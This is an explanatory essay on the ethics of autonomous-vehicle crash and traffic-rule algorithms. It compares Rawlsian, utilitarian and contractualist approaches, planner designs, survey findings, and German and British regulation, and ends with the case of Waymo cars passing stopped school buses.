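The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. He points out that leximin saves the greater number in one-against-many cases if the car has complete information. Suppose the car knows that whoever it hits will die. With survival as 1 and death as 0, swerving gives 0, 1 and 1, while going straight gives 0, 0 and 1. Under leximin, the car removes a 0 from each, compares the next-lowest values, and swerves. So it saves the two pedestrians when it knows what will happen, but may sacrifice them when it has only estimates that differ slightly.

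Keeling also uses a standard assumption about rational choice, the Archimedean property. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. The assumption implies that she will prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, provided C is unlikely enough. People make such gambles when they drive to work to save time, although they might die in a crash. Maximin rules out these gambles because it ranks options only by their worst result, however unlikely.

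With 999 pedestrians and one passenger, someone behind the veil who was equally likely to be anyone would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the passenger. Maximin would require her to accept a much lower chance of survival as any of the pedestrians, 0.45 instead of 0.95, to raise the passenger's chance only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45.

Leben's chapters on the theory and on driverless cars do not mention Keeling, but the thick veil suggests a reply. If the parties do not know how many people are in each position, they have no probabilities with which to assess the gamble. Leben also recognises that people take small risks with their lives for other benefits. He imagines a robot shop assistant that refuses to sell cigarettes because they slightly reduce the customer's chance of survival. He proposes letting people's consent change how the machine values their outcomes, which would allow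 the robot to sell the cigarettes, but a car about to crash has no time to ask for consent.

Another common objection is that if a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, maximin favours hitting the one with a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Leben answers that such crashes are too rare to make anyone give up a helmet, which is surely right. He also denies that the car unfairly "targets" the careful rider, since its purpose is to protect the person with the lowest chance of survival. That is less convincing, because the rider can object to the rule whatever its purpose. But a car that minimized expected deaths would hit the same rider, so the objection applies to any rule based only on chances of survival, not to maximin in particular.

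### Objections to the contract

Other problems would remain even if the parties used a different decision rule. Rawls's parties distribute primary goods, the things people need whatever else they want, such as liberties and opportunities. Keeling accepts that survival is such a good but doubts that a chance of survival is one. Leben's parties therefore choose between gambles on a primary good.

If the parties consider only which outcomes are possible, maximin gives them no reason to prefer either manoeuvre, because everyone in the example could die whichever way the car goes. To get an answer, Leben has to let the parties use the probability that a pedestrian will die but not the probability of being a pedestrian. The original position doesn't explain why they may use only the first.

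It is also unclear whether the parties should choose a manoeuvre for one collision, as Leben has them do, or a policy for all cars. Suppose everyone is a passenger as often as a pedestrian, and is in large and small groups equally often. A policy of minimizing expected deaths would then give each person the best chance of survival over a lifetime. Maximin would favour that policy, because even the worst-off person would do better under it. Maximin might not favour it if some people, such as those who always cycle alone, regularly faced larger groups in collisions. So someone can accept Rawls's contract and maximin but still reject Leben's algorithm.

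Finally, the algorithm does not consider who created the danger. The pedestrians may have run into the road against a red light while the passenger did nothing wrong. In Scanlon's version of the contract, where the parties know who they are, the passenger could cite this when objecting to a rule that makes the car swerve. Leben's parties can't raise this objection because they only see a list of survival chances.

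### A planner that combines several principles

Most driving involves much smaller risks than these, and a car that took none would never move. For ordinary traffic, Leben suggests treating the road as a landscape. The destination is a valley, and each obstacle is a hill whose height depends on the harm to the worst-off person in a collision. The car follows the slope downwards. He accepts that a strong enough pull towards the destination could outweigh the harm, much as a large enough benefit outweighs a penalty for breaking a rule.

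*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives the worst-off person a smaller role. Its planner generates many possible paths from the car's current position, estimates the risk each path poses to every road user, and chooses one. It then repeats the process at the next time step. A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 and depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Unlike Leben, the researchers deliberately leave out age.

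The planner first looks for paths that keep risk below a maximum acceptable level. For example, it may stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. If it finds acceptable paths, it adds the cost of risk to costs for comfort and slow progress, and takes the cheapest. If it finds none, it considers only risk, so passengers in a hurry can't outweigh anyone's safety in an emergency. The cost of risk for a path is

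$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B\,(J_B - J_R) + w_E\,J_E + w_M\,J_M$$

where each $w$ is a weight that the designers choose. The terms are:

- $J_B$, the average risk across all road users, which is the utilitarian part.
- $J_E$, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which favours equality.
- $J_M$, the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power $\gamma \geq 1$. It ignores how likely the harm is, and a higher power makes moderate harms count for less.
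- $J_R$, a reduction for people who are responsible for the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by a number $r$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and adds up the results.

The next table applies the first three terms to the car, its passenger and the two pedestrians. For simplicity, each person's chance of dying serves as both their risk and their harm, and $\gamma = 1$.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
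|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.233 | 0.370 |
| Inequality | 0.367 | 0.360 |
| Greatest harm | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **1.200** | **1.280** |

The planner swerves, unlike Leben's car. It would go straight only if the designers gave the greatest harm more than 2.6 times the weight of each of the other terms. With ten pedestrians, they would have to give it about eight times the weight, so the number of people now affects the decision. The decision also no longer depends on a difference of 0.001 in one person's chance.

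Responsibility can change the result. If the pedestrians ran out illegally and the designers set $r$ at 0.5 for each, the totals become 1.18 for swerving and 1.10 for going straight. This calculation divides $J_R$ by the number of road users, as the formula for $J_B$ does, but the printed formula for $J_R$ omits that step. Without it, increasing a responsible person's risk could lower the total, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent.

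They acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge. A car can detect that a pedestrian is breaking a traffic rule, but not that he is running for his life.

The equality term causes a more serious problem. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.1 and a cyclist a risk of 0.3, while another gives both a risk of 0.3, and the greatest possible harm is the same. With equal weights, the first path gets a penalty of 0.2 for average risk and 0.2 for inequality, or 0.4 in total. The second gets 0.3 for average risk and none for inequality, so the planner chooses it even though it is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. Neither leximin nor a simple sum of risks would ever lead to such a choice. Designers can prevent it in two-person cases by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

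### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. The researchers gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk.

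Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The risk to the car's occupants was similar under both, but other road users faced much lower risks under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, and their risk fell by more than the occupants' risk rose. They still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision does them more harm.

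The harm from the simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, though less clearly. The ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents.

The results show that a car can protect other people much better without becoming much more dangerous for its passengers. But neither comparison planner minimized total risk or applied maximin alone, so the results don't show that combining the principles is better than using one of them. Testing against such planners would also have checked Leben's prediction that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions in total, while a contractarian one might have fewer fatal collisions. With accurate estimates, though, a car that minimized the sum of everyone's chances of dying would have the fewest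 expected deaths in each choice it faced.

### Justifying the weights

A mixture avoids some of the worst results of maximin, but it is harder to justify to the people it harms. Leben can tell an injured pedestrian that the other manoeuvre would have left someone with an even lower chance of survival. A utilitarian can tell her that it would probably have killed more people. The designers of the mixed planner can tell her that the other path had a higher weighted total, but she can reasonably ask why they chose those weights. The arguments for the separate principles don't justify the weights, because someone who accepts Leben's argument from the original position has no reason to add a utilitarian term, and a utilitarian has no reason to add one for equality.

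Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. They want the final weights to come from a social consensus among all road users, and plan to begin with studies of what users prefer. This contract would differ from Leben's because it relies on what people actually agree to. Those people would know whether they usually drive or walk, and drivers might outnumber cyclists.

Either of the original theories could also supply the weights. A rule utilitarian would choose the weights that would do the most good if all cars used them, and could test candidates in simulations. Parties behind the veil could choose them without knowing how they would travel. In both cases a single theory would justify the whole formula, and the separate terms would be a practical way of applying that theory.

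Geisslinger and colleagues also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different weights. Individual choice would bring back the problem they set out to solve. They cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others, and a buyer who could adjust the weights could make the ethical planner behave much like the selfish one.

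## One compulsory crash setting for every car

A buyer who can choose how her car crashes will be tempted to protect herself. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that this freedom would leave her less safe, because every other buyer would face the same temptation. They concluded that a compulsory setting that minimizes total harm would be in everyone's interest. Their premises are contractarian, since they appeal only to self-interest, but lead to a rule that a utilitarian would choose.

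### Why free choice makes everyone less safe

Hübner and White (2018) set out the argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* before criticising it. In this argument, owners choose between a setting that puts the car's occupants first and one that aims for the best overall result for everyone the crash might affect.

Suppose every unavoidable crash involves a car with one passenger and five pedestrians. The car can swerve into a wall, which kills the passenger, or go straight on, which kills the pedestrians. Everyone rides and walks equally often. Each year a person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the passenger in such a crash and a 5 in 100,000 chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of death per 100,000. (The numbers are invented.)

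| | Other cars minimize harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| **Her car minimizes harm** | 1 | 6 |
| **Her car protects her** | 0 | 5 |

Whatever the other owners do, an owner lowers her own risk by 1 if her car protects her. But if all owners reason this way, each faces a risk of 5 instead of 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with risks in place of payoffs. Gauthier's solution, cooperating only with other cooperators, would be hard to apply because the car would have to find out how each pedestrian had set her own car.

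Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to choose self-protection as more owners do so. Many people would accept some risk for the greater good, but not if selfish drivers take advantage of them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* adds that owners who could choose more detailed settings would program their cars to save their own families or people like themselves.

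*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or compulsory. But as Hübner and White point out, a car in an unavoidable crash will do something, whether or not anyone planned it. Without a setting, the rest of the control software determines who is hit.

### From equal chances to the least harm

The payoff table compares only two settings, so it doesn't show that minimizing harm is better than every other rule. To show that it is, Gogoll and Müller assume that each person is equally likely to be in any position in a future accident. Hübner and White trace this reasoning to John Harsanyi, who used it in 1953 to argue about how a society should distribute resources.

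Harsanyi imagines someone choosing an arrangement for a community of $n$ people. She has a chance of $1/n$ of ending up in each position, and she wants the highest expected utility for herself. If $u_i$ is the utility of the person in position $i$, her expected utility is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

If a self-interested person is equally likely to be anyone in the community, their expected utility equals the community's average utility, so they choose what an average utilitarian would. When the number of people is the same under every option, as it is in a crash, the option with the highest average utility also has the highest total.

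In the crash with one passenger and five pedestrians, $n$ is 6. With survival counted as 1 and death as 0, $W$ is 5/6 if the car swerves and 1/6 if it goes straight. The person choosing the setting has a 1/6 risk of death if the car swerves and a 5/6 risk if it goes straight, so she wants it to swerve. Because she is choosing a rule for all cars, her contract leads to a form of rule utilitarianism.

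The result also depends on counting every life equally. Suppose the passenger has 60 years left to live and each pedestrian has 10. Measured in years of life, swerving saves 50 and going straight saves 60, so the same chooser would want the car to go straight.

Rawls considered and rejected Harsanyi's kind of argument in *A Theory of Justice*. The parties in the original position have no evidence that they are equally likely to be anyone, so he thought they shouldn't risk their futures on that assumption. They could also lose things that no gain would make up for, and they have to choose principles they could honestly keep to if things turned out badly for them. His deepest objection was that utilitarianism treats gains and losses to different people as if they all happened to one person.

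Harsanyi can answer that he assumes equal chances to be impartial, not as an estimate that needs evidence. Rawls's worry about unacceptable losses is also weaker in a crash than in the design of a society. He wanted to guarantee everyone a decent minimum, but here somebody dies whichever way the car goes. The deepest objection remains that the passenger who dies gets nothing from the survival of the five pedestrians. The car would carry out the agreement for her, but she could still refuse to ride in it.

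### A person who never rides in a car

Hübner and White explain that Harsanyi imposes the assumption of equal chances as a moral constraint, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact, because nobody can foresee their position in a future accident. That is true of any one accident, but someone who never rides in a car knows that they will never be the passenger.

A pedestrian has no complaint about the crash with five pedestrians, since a car that minimizes harm spares her. So suppose a second kind of crash is equally common, in which a car with five passengers meets one pedestrian and again has to kill one side or the other. One crash of each kind has six places for pedestrians and six for passengers. The table shows a person's chance of dying in one of these crashes, depending on which places she might be in.

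| Setting | Any of the 12 places | Only a pedestrian's place | Only a passenger's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimize harm | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Protect pedestrians | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Only people who could end up as either passengers or pedestrians prefer harm minimization to every other setting. Someone who never rides in a car would rather have cars that always protect pedestrians, and someone who never walks anywhere would rather have cars that always protect passengers. Minimizing harm is an obvious compromise between them, but self-interest alone doesn't lead them to it. In a contract for mutual advantage, the outcome would depend on what each side could threaten or offer.

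A contractarian could reply that the non-rider still benefits from self-driving cars if they have far fewer crashes than human drivers. This is a good reason for her to accept some bargain, but it doesn't determine which setting she should accept, because all three might make her safer than she is today.

Harsanyi's version avoids the problem by requiring her to choose as if she might be anyone. The argument then depends on impartiality, which is a moral premise, but Gogoll and Müller wanted to derive the rule from self-interest without relying on a moral theory.

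### Bystanders and the survival lottery

Hübner and White object to harm minimization even if everyone has equal chances. They compare it to the survival lottery, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. Everyone in a society gets a number. Whenever organ transplants could save two or more patients and no organs are available, a computer picks a number at random. Doctors then kill the person who holds it and give that person's organs to the patients. The lottery is more likely to save each member of the society than to kill them, so the reasoning that favours harm-minimizing cars also favours the lottery, which most people think would be wrong.

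Hübner and White argue that both schemes ignore the difference between people who are involved in a danger and those who are not. They think a car should not drive onto the pavement or into a café to save its occupants, even if fewer people would die. They accept that the car should minimize harm among people who are already involved. Gogoll and Müller leave open in a footnote who counts as affected, and whether this includes pedestrians. Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's contract gives no principled reason to leave bystanders out of the calculation, since anyone might turn out to be a bystander.

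Hübner and White offer two definitions of an uninvolved person and don't choose between them. Under the first, a person is uninvolved when she would be unharmed if the car took no action. This definition draws on Philippa Foot's distinction between the right not to be harmed and the right to be helped. Under the second, a person is uninvolved if she can legitimately expect to be safe where she is and has not accepted the risks of traffic. This definition is based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that people can have stronger or weaker claims.

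These definitions give different answers. If the car did nothing, a motorcyclist in the next lane would be unharmed, though he has accepted the risks of traffic, while a café customer in the path of a skidding car would be hit, though she has accepted no such risk. An engineer would also have to define "no action" for a machine that steers all the time, which might mean following the planned path, holding the wheel still or braking in lane.

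A contractarian can answer the lottery comparison in part. People who lived with such a lottery would fear it every day and might avoid doctors. Similarly, people who knew that cars might swerve into cafés would enjoy sitting outside a café less. Someone who cares about more than her chance of survival therefore has a reason to agree to a rule that protects bystanders. A rule utilitarian would also take this fear into account. Hübner and White add that cars with fixed limits are easier for other drivers to predict.

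However, both the contract and rule utilitarianism would allow the car to hit the bystander if enough lives were at stake, because the benefits would then outweigh the fear. Hitting the bystander would still be wrong under the rights that Hübner and White take from Foot, however many people it saved.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Gogoll and Müller thought the public would accept harm minimization, and cited survey evidence that people were comfortable with utilitarian cars. Hübner and White point out that the same research also found the opposite attitude among buyers.

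Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents, with 182 to 451 people in each, for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, expanded 2016). They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so the samples did not necessarily represent the population. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

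People were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers at a median of 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a car that minimized casualties. Another group divided 100 points between different algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a setting for other people's cars, but only 33 as a setting they would buy.

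They didn't support legal enforcement either, with average agreement below the midpoint of the scale even when an algorithm would save ten lives. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required it to minimize casualties.

Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that a compulsory setting might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 90 of every 100 deaths that human drivers would cause, and the compulsory setting would prevent one more. If the setting reduced the number of self-driving cars on the road by more than about 1.1 per cent, total deaths would rise.

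Hardly any of these people could have ridden in the kind of car they were asked about, and Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that attitudes might change. Later studies have found much the same divide. In a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim, described in the review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), people rated utilitarian algorithms as more ethical and better for society, but they trusted selfish ones more and were more willing to use them and pay extra for them.

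The divide varies by country. In a survey for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, most people in Japan wanted cars to give priority to pedestrians, while people in the UK disagreed about which setting was best. In both countries, cars with a compulsory setting, whichever it was, attracted fewer potential buyers than cars with no setting specified. The researchers conclude that letting owners choose might save the most lives, at least at first, and that people behind a veil of ignorance would therefore agree to it. The evidence for this is indirect, because people who are told nothing about the setting may assume they would like it.

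So the veil can support either policy, depending on what people behind it expect others to do. Gogoll and Müller compare settings among people who all have self-driving cars, while the survey researchers also count people who would refuse to buy one. This is the problem of partial compliance again, and its size depends on whether people would keep refusing once they were used to the cars. The problem would also shrink if transport companies owned most self-driving cars, since passengers don't choose a shuttle's software, although they can still refuse to ride in it.

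### Germany's rules of 2017 and its act of 2021

The German transport minister's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving produced 20 rules in 2017, and parliament adopted some of them in its 2021 act on autonomous driving. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) compares the rules with the act. Lütge was a member of the commission. The table adds the theory that each position fits best.

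| | The commission's rules | The act of 2021 | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numbers of people** | No offsetting of victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm, with no clear rule about numbers | Contractualism for the ban on offsetting; rule utilitarianism or Harsanyi's contract for the exception |
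| **Personal features** | No distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | No weighting by personal characteristics | Rawls's original position, in part |
| **Uninvolved people** | Those who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice them | No specific protection | Contractualism |
| **Property** | Human life comes first | Human life comes first | All of them |

The commission's explanation of its rule about numbers comes close to Harsanyi's argument. The commission suggests that programming cars to minimize victims could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". The rule would then have been in everyone's interest, including those it later harmed, because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can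 identify in advance.

But the condition is hard to meet. If cars switched from protecting passengers to minimizing harm, the risk to the person in the earlier example who only ever rides would rise from 0 to 1/6, while the risk to the person who never rides would fall from 1 to 1/6.

The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. Like Scanlon's contractualism, this appeal to dignity rules out adding up the interests of different people, though it is not a contract argument. Where several people are already in imminent danger, the commission thinks it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but its members could not fully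 agree about such cases.

The commission also rejected any duty on a car's user to sacrifice his own life for others. Gogoll and Müller's setting would require that sacrifice of the passenger whose car swerves into the wall to save five pedestrians, so the commission probably would not have accepted it.

Social contract theory may not support the ban on personal features. Rawls's parties don't know their ages, so they can't favour their own age group, but they might still agree to favour the young, who have more years to lose. Harsanyi's chooser did so when she counted years of life. Rule utilitarians could support the ban because cars often misjudge people's ages, or because old people would be afraid to go out without it. The ban also makes it doubtful that a car in Germany could include age in its estimates of survival, as Leben suggests.

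Kriebitz and colleagues complain that the act doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear, for example, whether a car may consider that a pedestrian is crossing illegally. They think the act probably follows the commission in opposing trade-offs between lives, but they want legislators to state this clearly instead of leaving it to companies.

Germany's legal framework for these cars is still in force. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service describes how road traffic law regulates automated and autonomous driving by how much a driver is still involved. Legislators last amended the act's implementing decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), in May 2026. The German digital industry association Bitkom complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the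 move from trials to regular operation has stalled, so the crash rules have applied to little traffic.

As issued in 2022, the decree partly filled the gap about uninvolved people. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give the protection of other road users or uninvolved third parties lower priority than that of its occupants. This rules out the setting that every owner is tempted to choose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not require cars to minimize harm. A car that chose at random between the passenger and the five pedestrians would seem to comply. If every car chose at random, each person's yearly risk in the first example would be 3 in 100,000, compared with 5 in 100,000 if all cars protected their occupants and 1 in 100,000 if they all minimized harm.

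## When a driverless car may break a traffic rule

Driverless cars rarely have to choose whom to hit, but they often face situations in which following a traffic rule causes problems. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) notes that international test scenarios focus on avoiding collisions, which benefits everyone, and omit many hard cases from everyday driving.

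Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in the car's lane on a two-lane street while its driver unloads. The centre line is solid, so drivers must normally stay on their own side. The oncoming lane looks clear. The car can wait behind the truck or cross the line and go round it.

### What each theory permits

An act utilitarian weighs the delay against the risk. Suppose the truck will stay for four more minutes and the car is a shared taxi with six passengers, so crossing saves 24 minutes in total. Crossing also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that costs someone 40 years of life, or about 21 million minutes, so the expected loss is 21 minutes. If a minute of waiting is as bad as a minute of lost life, the car should cross. With five passengers, or a risk of 1.2 in a million, it should wait. (The numbers are invented, but a real car would have to work with differences about as small.)

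A rule utilitarian compares the consequences of different rules if every driver who meets a stopped truck follows them. If nobody crossed the centre line, one delivery could close a street, but if everyone crossed whenever the gain seemed worth the risk, oncoming drivers could no longer rely on the line. A narrower rule would probably work better than either, allowing drivers to cross only to pass something stationary, and only slowly and with a clear view of enough empty road. A rule utilitarian also has to count the effect on delivery drivers, who may double-park more often once they know that traffic will flow round them.

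Self-interested road users could agree to the same narrow rule, since most of them are sometimes stuck behind a truck and sometimes coming the other way. On Scanlon's view, an oncoming cyclist could reasonably reject a rule that let cars force her to the kerb to save other people a few minutes, but she has little reason to object if a car crosses into her lane when she is nowhere near. The theories therefore agree about an empty road. They can disagree when many drivers are waiting and one cyclist is approaching, because only utilitarians add up everyone's delay.

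### Duties taken from the law of the road

J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and colleagues at Ford looked for the contract in existing law. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), they treat traffic codes, court decisions and instructions to juries as a social contract for driving. At its centre is the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. They derive four principles:

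- **Principle 0.** The car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1.** The car may set aside a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, following the rule would do more harm, and breaking it would not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
- **Principle 2A.** Otherwise, the car obeys every explicit traffic rule.
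- **Principle 2B.** Where a rule requires judgement, the car chooses manoeuvres that help it or other traffic to move, provided they create no unreasonable risk.

Whether the car may cross the line to pass a double-parked truck depends on the wording of the local law. If the law forbids crossing except to avoid a hazard or obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car treat the truck as an obstruction and go round it. If the law forbids crossing outright, they would have the car wait, because it faces a delay rather than an imminent collision. They advise developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators instead of programming cars to ignore it.

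Principle 1 follows the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits to breaking the law but argues they had no reasonable alternative. In Florida, for example, the threatened harm must be real and imminent, and must outweigh the harm the defendant caused. A Texas court has held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

Some developers want driverless cars to speed when the drivers around them do. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes answers that there is no legal basis for this. D'Amato and colleagues add that if cars obey the traffic code, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the code, which works less well with human drivers. Their argument is rule-utilitarian because it defends obeying the code by the results of general compliance.

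D'Amato and colleagues also claim that, according to social contract theory, the only ethical requirement is to fulfil legal duties. This claim is too strong, because a legislature can pass a traffic rule that Rawls's or Scanlon's parties would reject. Developers who complain to regulators about a bad rule must also be judging it by a standard other than the current law.

### When someone else breaks the rules first

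Now suppose the truck has parked at the kerb, leaving the lane open, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it into the car's path. D'Amato and colleagues call her the *imminent hazard*. They surround the car with a "duty of care envelope", the minimum distance it must keep from other people and objects to meet its duty. The envelope changes with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. The car then works through these options in order:

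1. It looks for a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps the required distance from everyone.
2. If there is none, it accepts coming closer to the pedestrian, as long as it doesn't hit her.
3. If that also fails, it may break the traffic code, but it must keep its distance from everyone else and be able to return to lawful driving or a safe state.
4. As a last resort, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still without endangering anyone else.

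If a pedestrian is in its path and the oncoming lane is empty, the driverless car crosses the line to avoid her. If another car is coming, the driverless car stays in its lane and brakes, even if it will hit her. Gerdes argues that drivers who obey the rules expect to travel safely, so the car should resolve the conflict with the pedestrian, who created it. The car still owes her care, but it must not endanger anyone else.

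This protects bystanders much as Hübner and White wanted, and engineers can program it as a set of distances. But D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so the car may not scrape an oncoming van to save the pedestrian's life.

The person treated as the imminent hazard may also have done nothing wrong. D'Amato and colleagues include cases in which the car failed to keep its distance, perhaps because it detected someone too late. That person then gets weaker protection than everyone else, and Gerdes's argument about who created the conflict doesn't justify this. A better defence would be that the car's first mistake doesn't justify endangering a second person.

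### New rules that road users agree to

Mihály Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute MTA SZTAKI, thinks road users need a new agreement. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, he proposes that the car industry stop looking for moral truths, suggest rules for driverless cars and ask all road users to accept a compromise. He expects this to be easier than most political bargains because the same person may walk in the morning, cycle at midday and take a driverless taxi at night. Many people do switch between ways of travelling, but those who never ride in cars would bargain from a different position.

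Héder's example of a rule is that in an emergency the car brakes hard but never swerves, because it can't be certain what it has detected and a pedestrian may jump in the same direction. If people knew that cars swerved to save larger groups, someone could trick a car into killing its passengers by stepping in front of it. Héder wants the rules to be simple, well known and consistently applied, like the rule that drivers stop at a red light even when the road is empty for kilometres.

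He admits that some people would die whom a human driver might have saved, but he expects road users to adapt to predictable cars, so that fewer such emergencies arise. This argument also depends on what happens when everyone knows and follows the rule. A child who runs into the road may not know it, and her parents could reasonably object to a car that hit her when it could have swerved into an empty lane.

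*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) gives another contractarian reason for a car to follow the traffic code in a dilemma. The code settles conflicting claims in ordinary traffic, so if the car breaks it, whoever loses out can complain of unfairness. But when the oncoming lane is empty, crossing the line puts nobody at a disadvantage. D'Amato and colleagues' rule therefore seems better in that case, provided the car can reliably tell that the lane is empty.

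| | Truck blocks the lane, oncoming lane clear | Pedestrian steps out, oncoming lane clear | Pedestrian steps out, another car coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act utilitarianism** | Cross if the time saved outweighs the risk | Cross | Choose the path with the least expected harm |
| **D'Amato and colleagues** | Depends on the wording of the law | Cross | Brake in lane |
| **Héder** | Follow whatever rule road users have agreed | Brake in lane | Brake in lane |

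### Britain's careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires Britain's transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. Its aims are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving. This benchmark is higher than the average standard of driving, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

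Gerdes similarly argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that society has already decided how safe is safe enough through the duties it places on human drivers.

The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport opened a public consultation on it on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), which ran until 9 September, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In October the industry body techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would now analyse the responses. BIBA expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

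The draft's ten principles require cars, among other things, to obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, behave predictably, respond to hazards and seek to minimize harm. Cars should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so a reduction in total injuries would not justify making the roads much more dangerous for cyclists. In their response to the consultation, Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts object that the duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard.

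The standard covers both outcomes and accepted expectations, but at different stages. Before a car goes on the road, officials will assess its behaviour. For the truck, they could ask whether a careful and competent driver would go round it, and how slowly. Once cars are in use, the transport secretary must report every year on how safe they have been.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one because early deployments will be too small for statistically significant results, good benchmarks are hard to find, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. Instead, it assumes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer overall. A rule utilitarian would defend the principles in the same way, and the yearly reports could show whether the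 assumption is correct.

The procedure also somewhat resembles a real contract, because ministers must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement. But the principles about traffic law and minimizing harm may conflict if a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line. The draft does not rank its principles, whereas D'Amato and colleagues offer a ranking. Under the Act, a car can drive "legally" without perfect obedience, as long as its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. This leaves open how many offences are acceptable.

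### Cars that drove past stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus stops signalling. Children who cross in front of the bus rely on this. From September 2025, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly broke the rule.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of its cars in mid-September |
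| 22 September 2025 | A car slows for a school bus and then drives on, the first event Waymo traces to the fault |
| 17 October 2025 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs corrected software |
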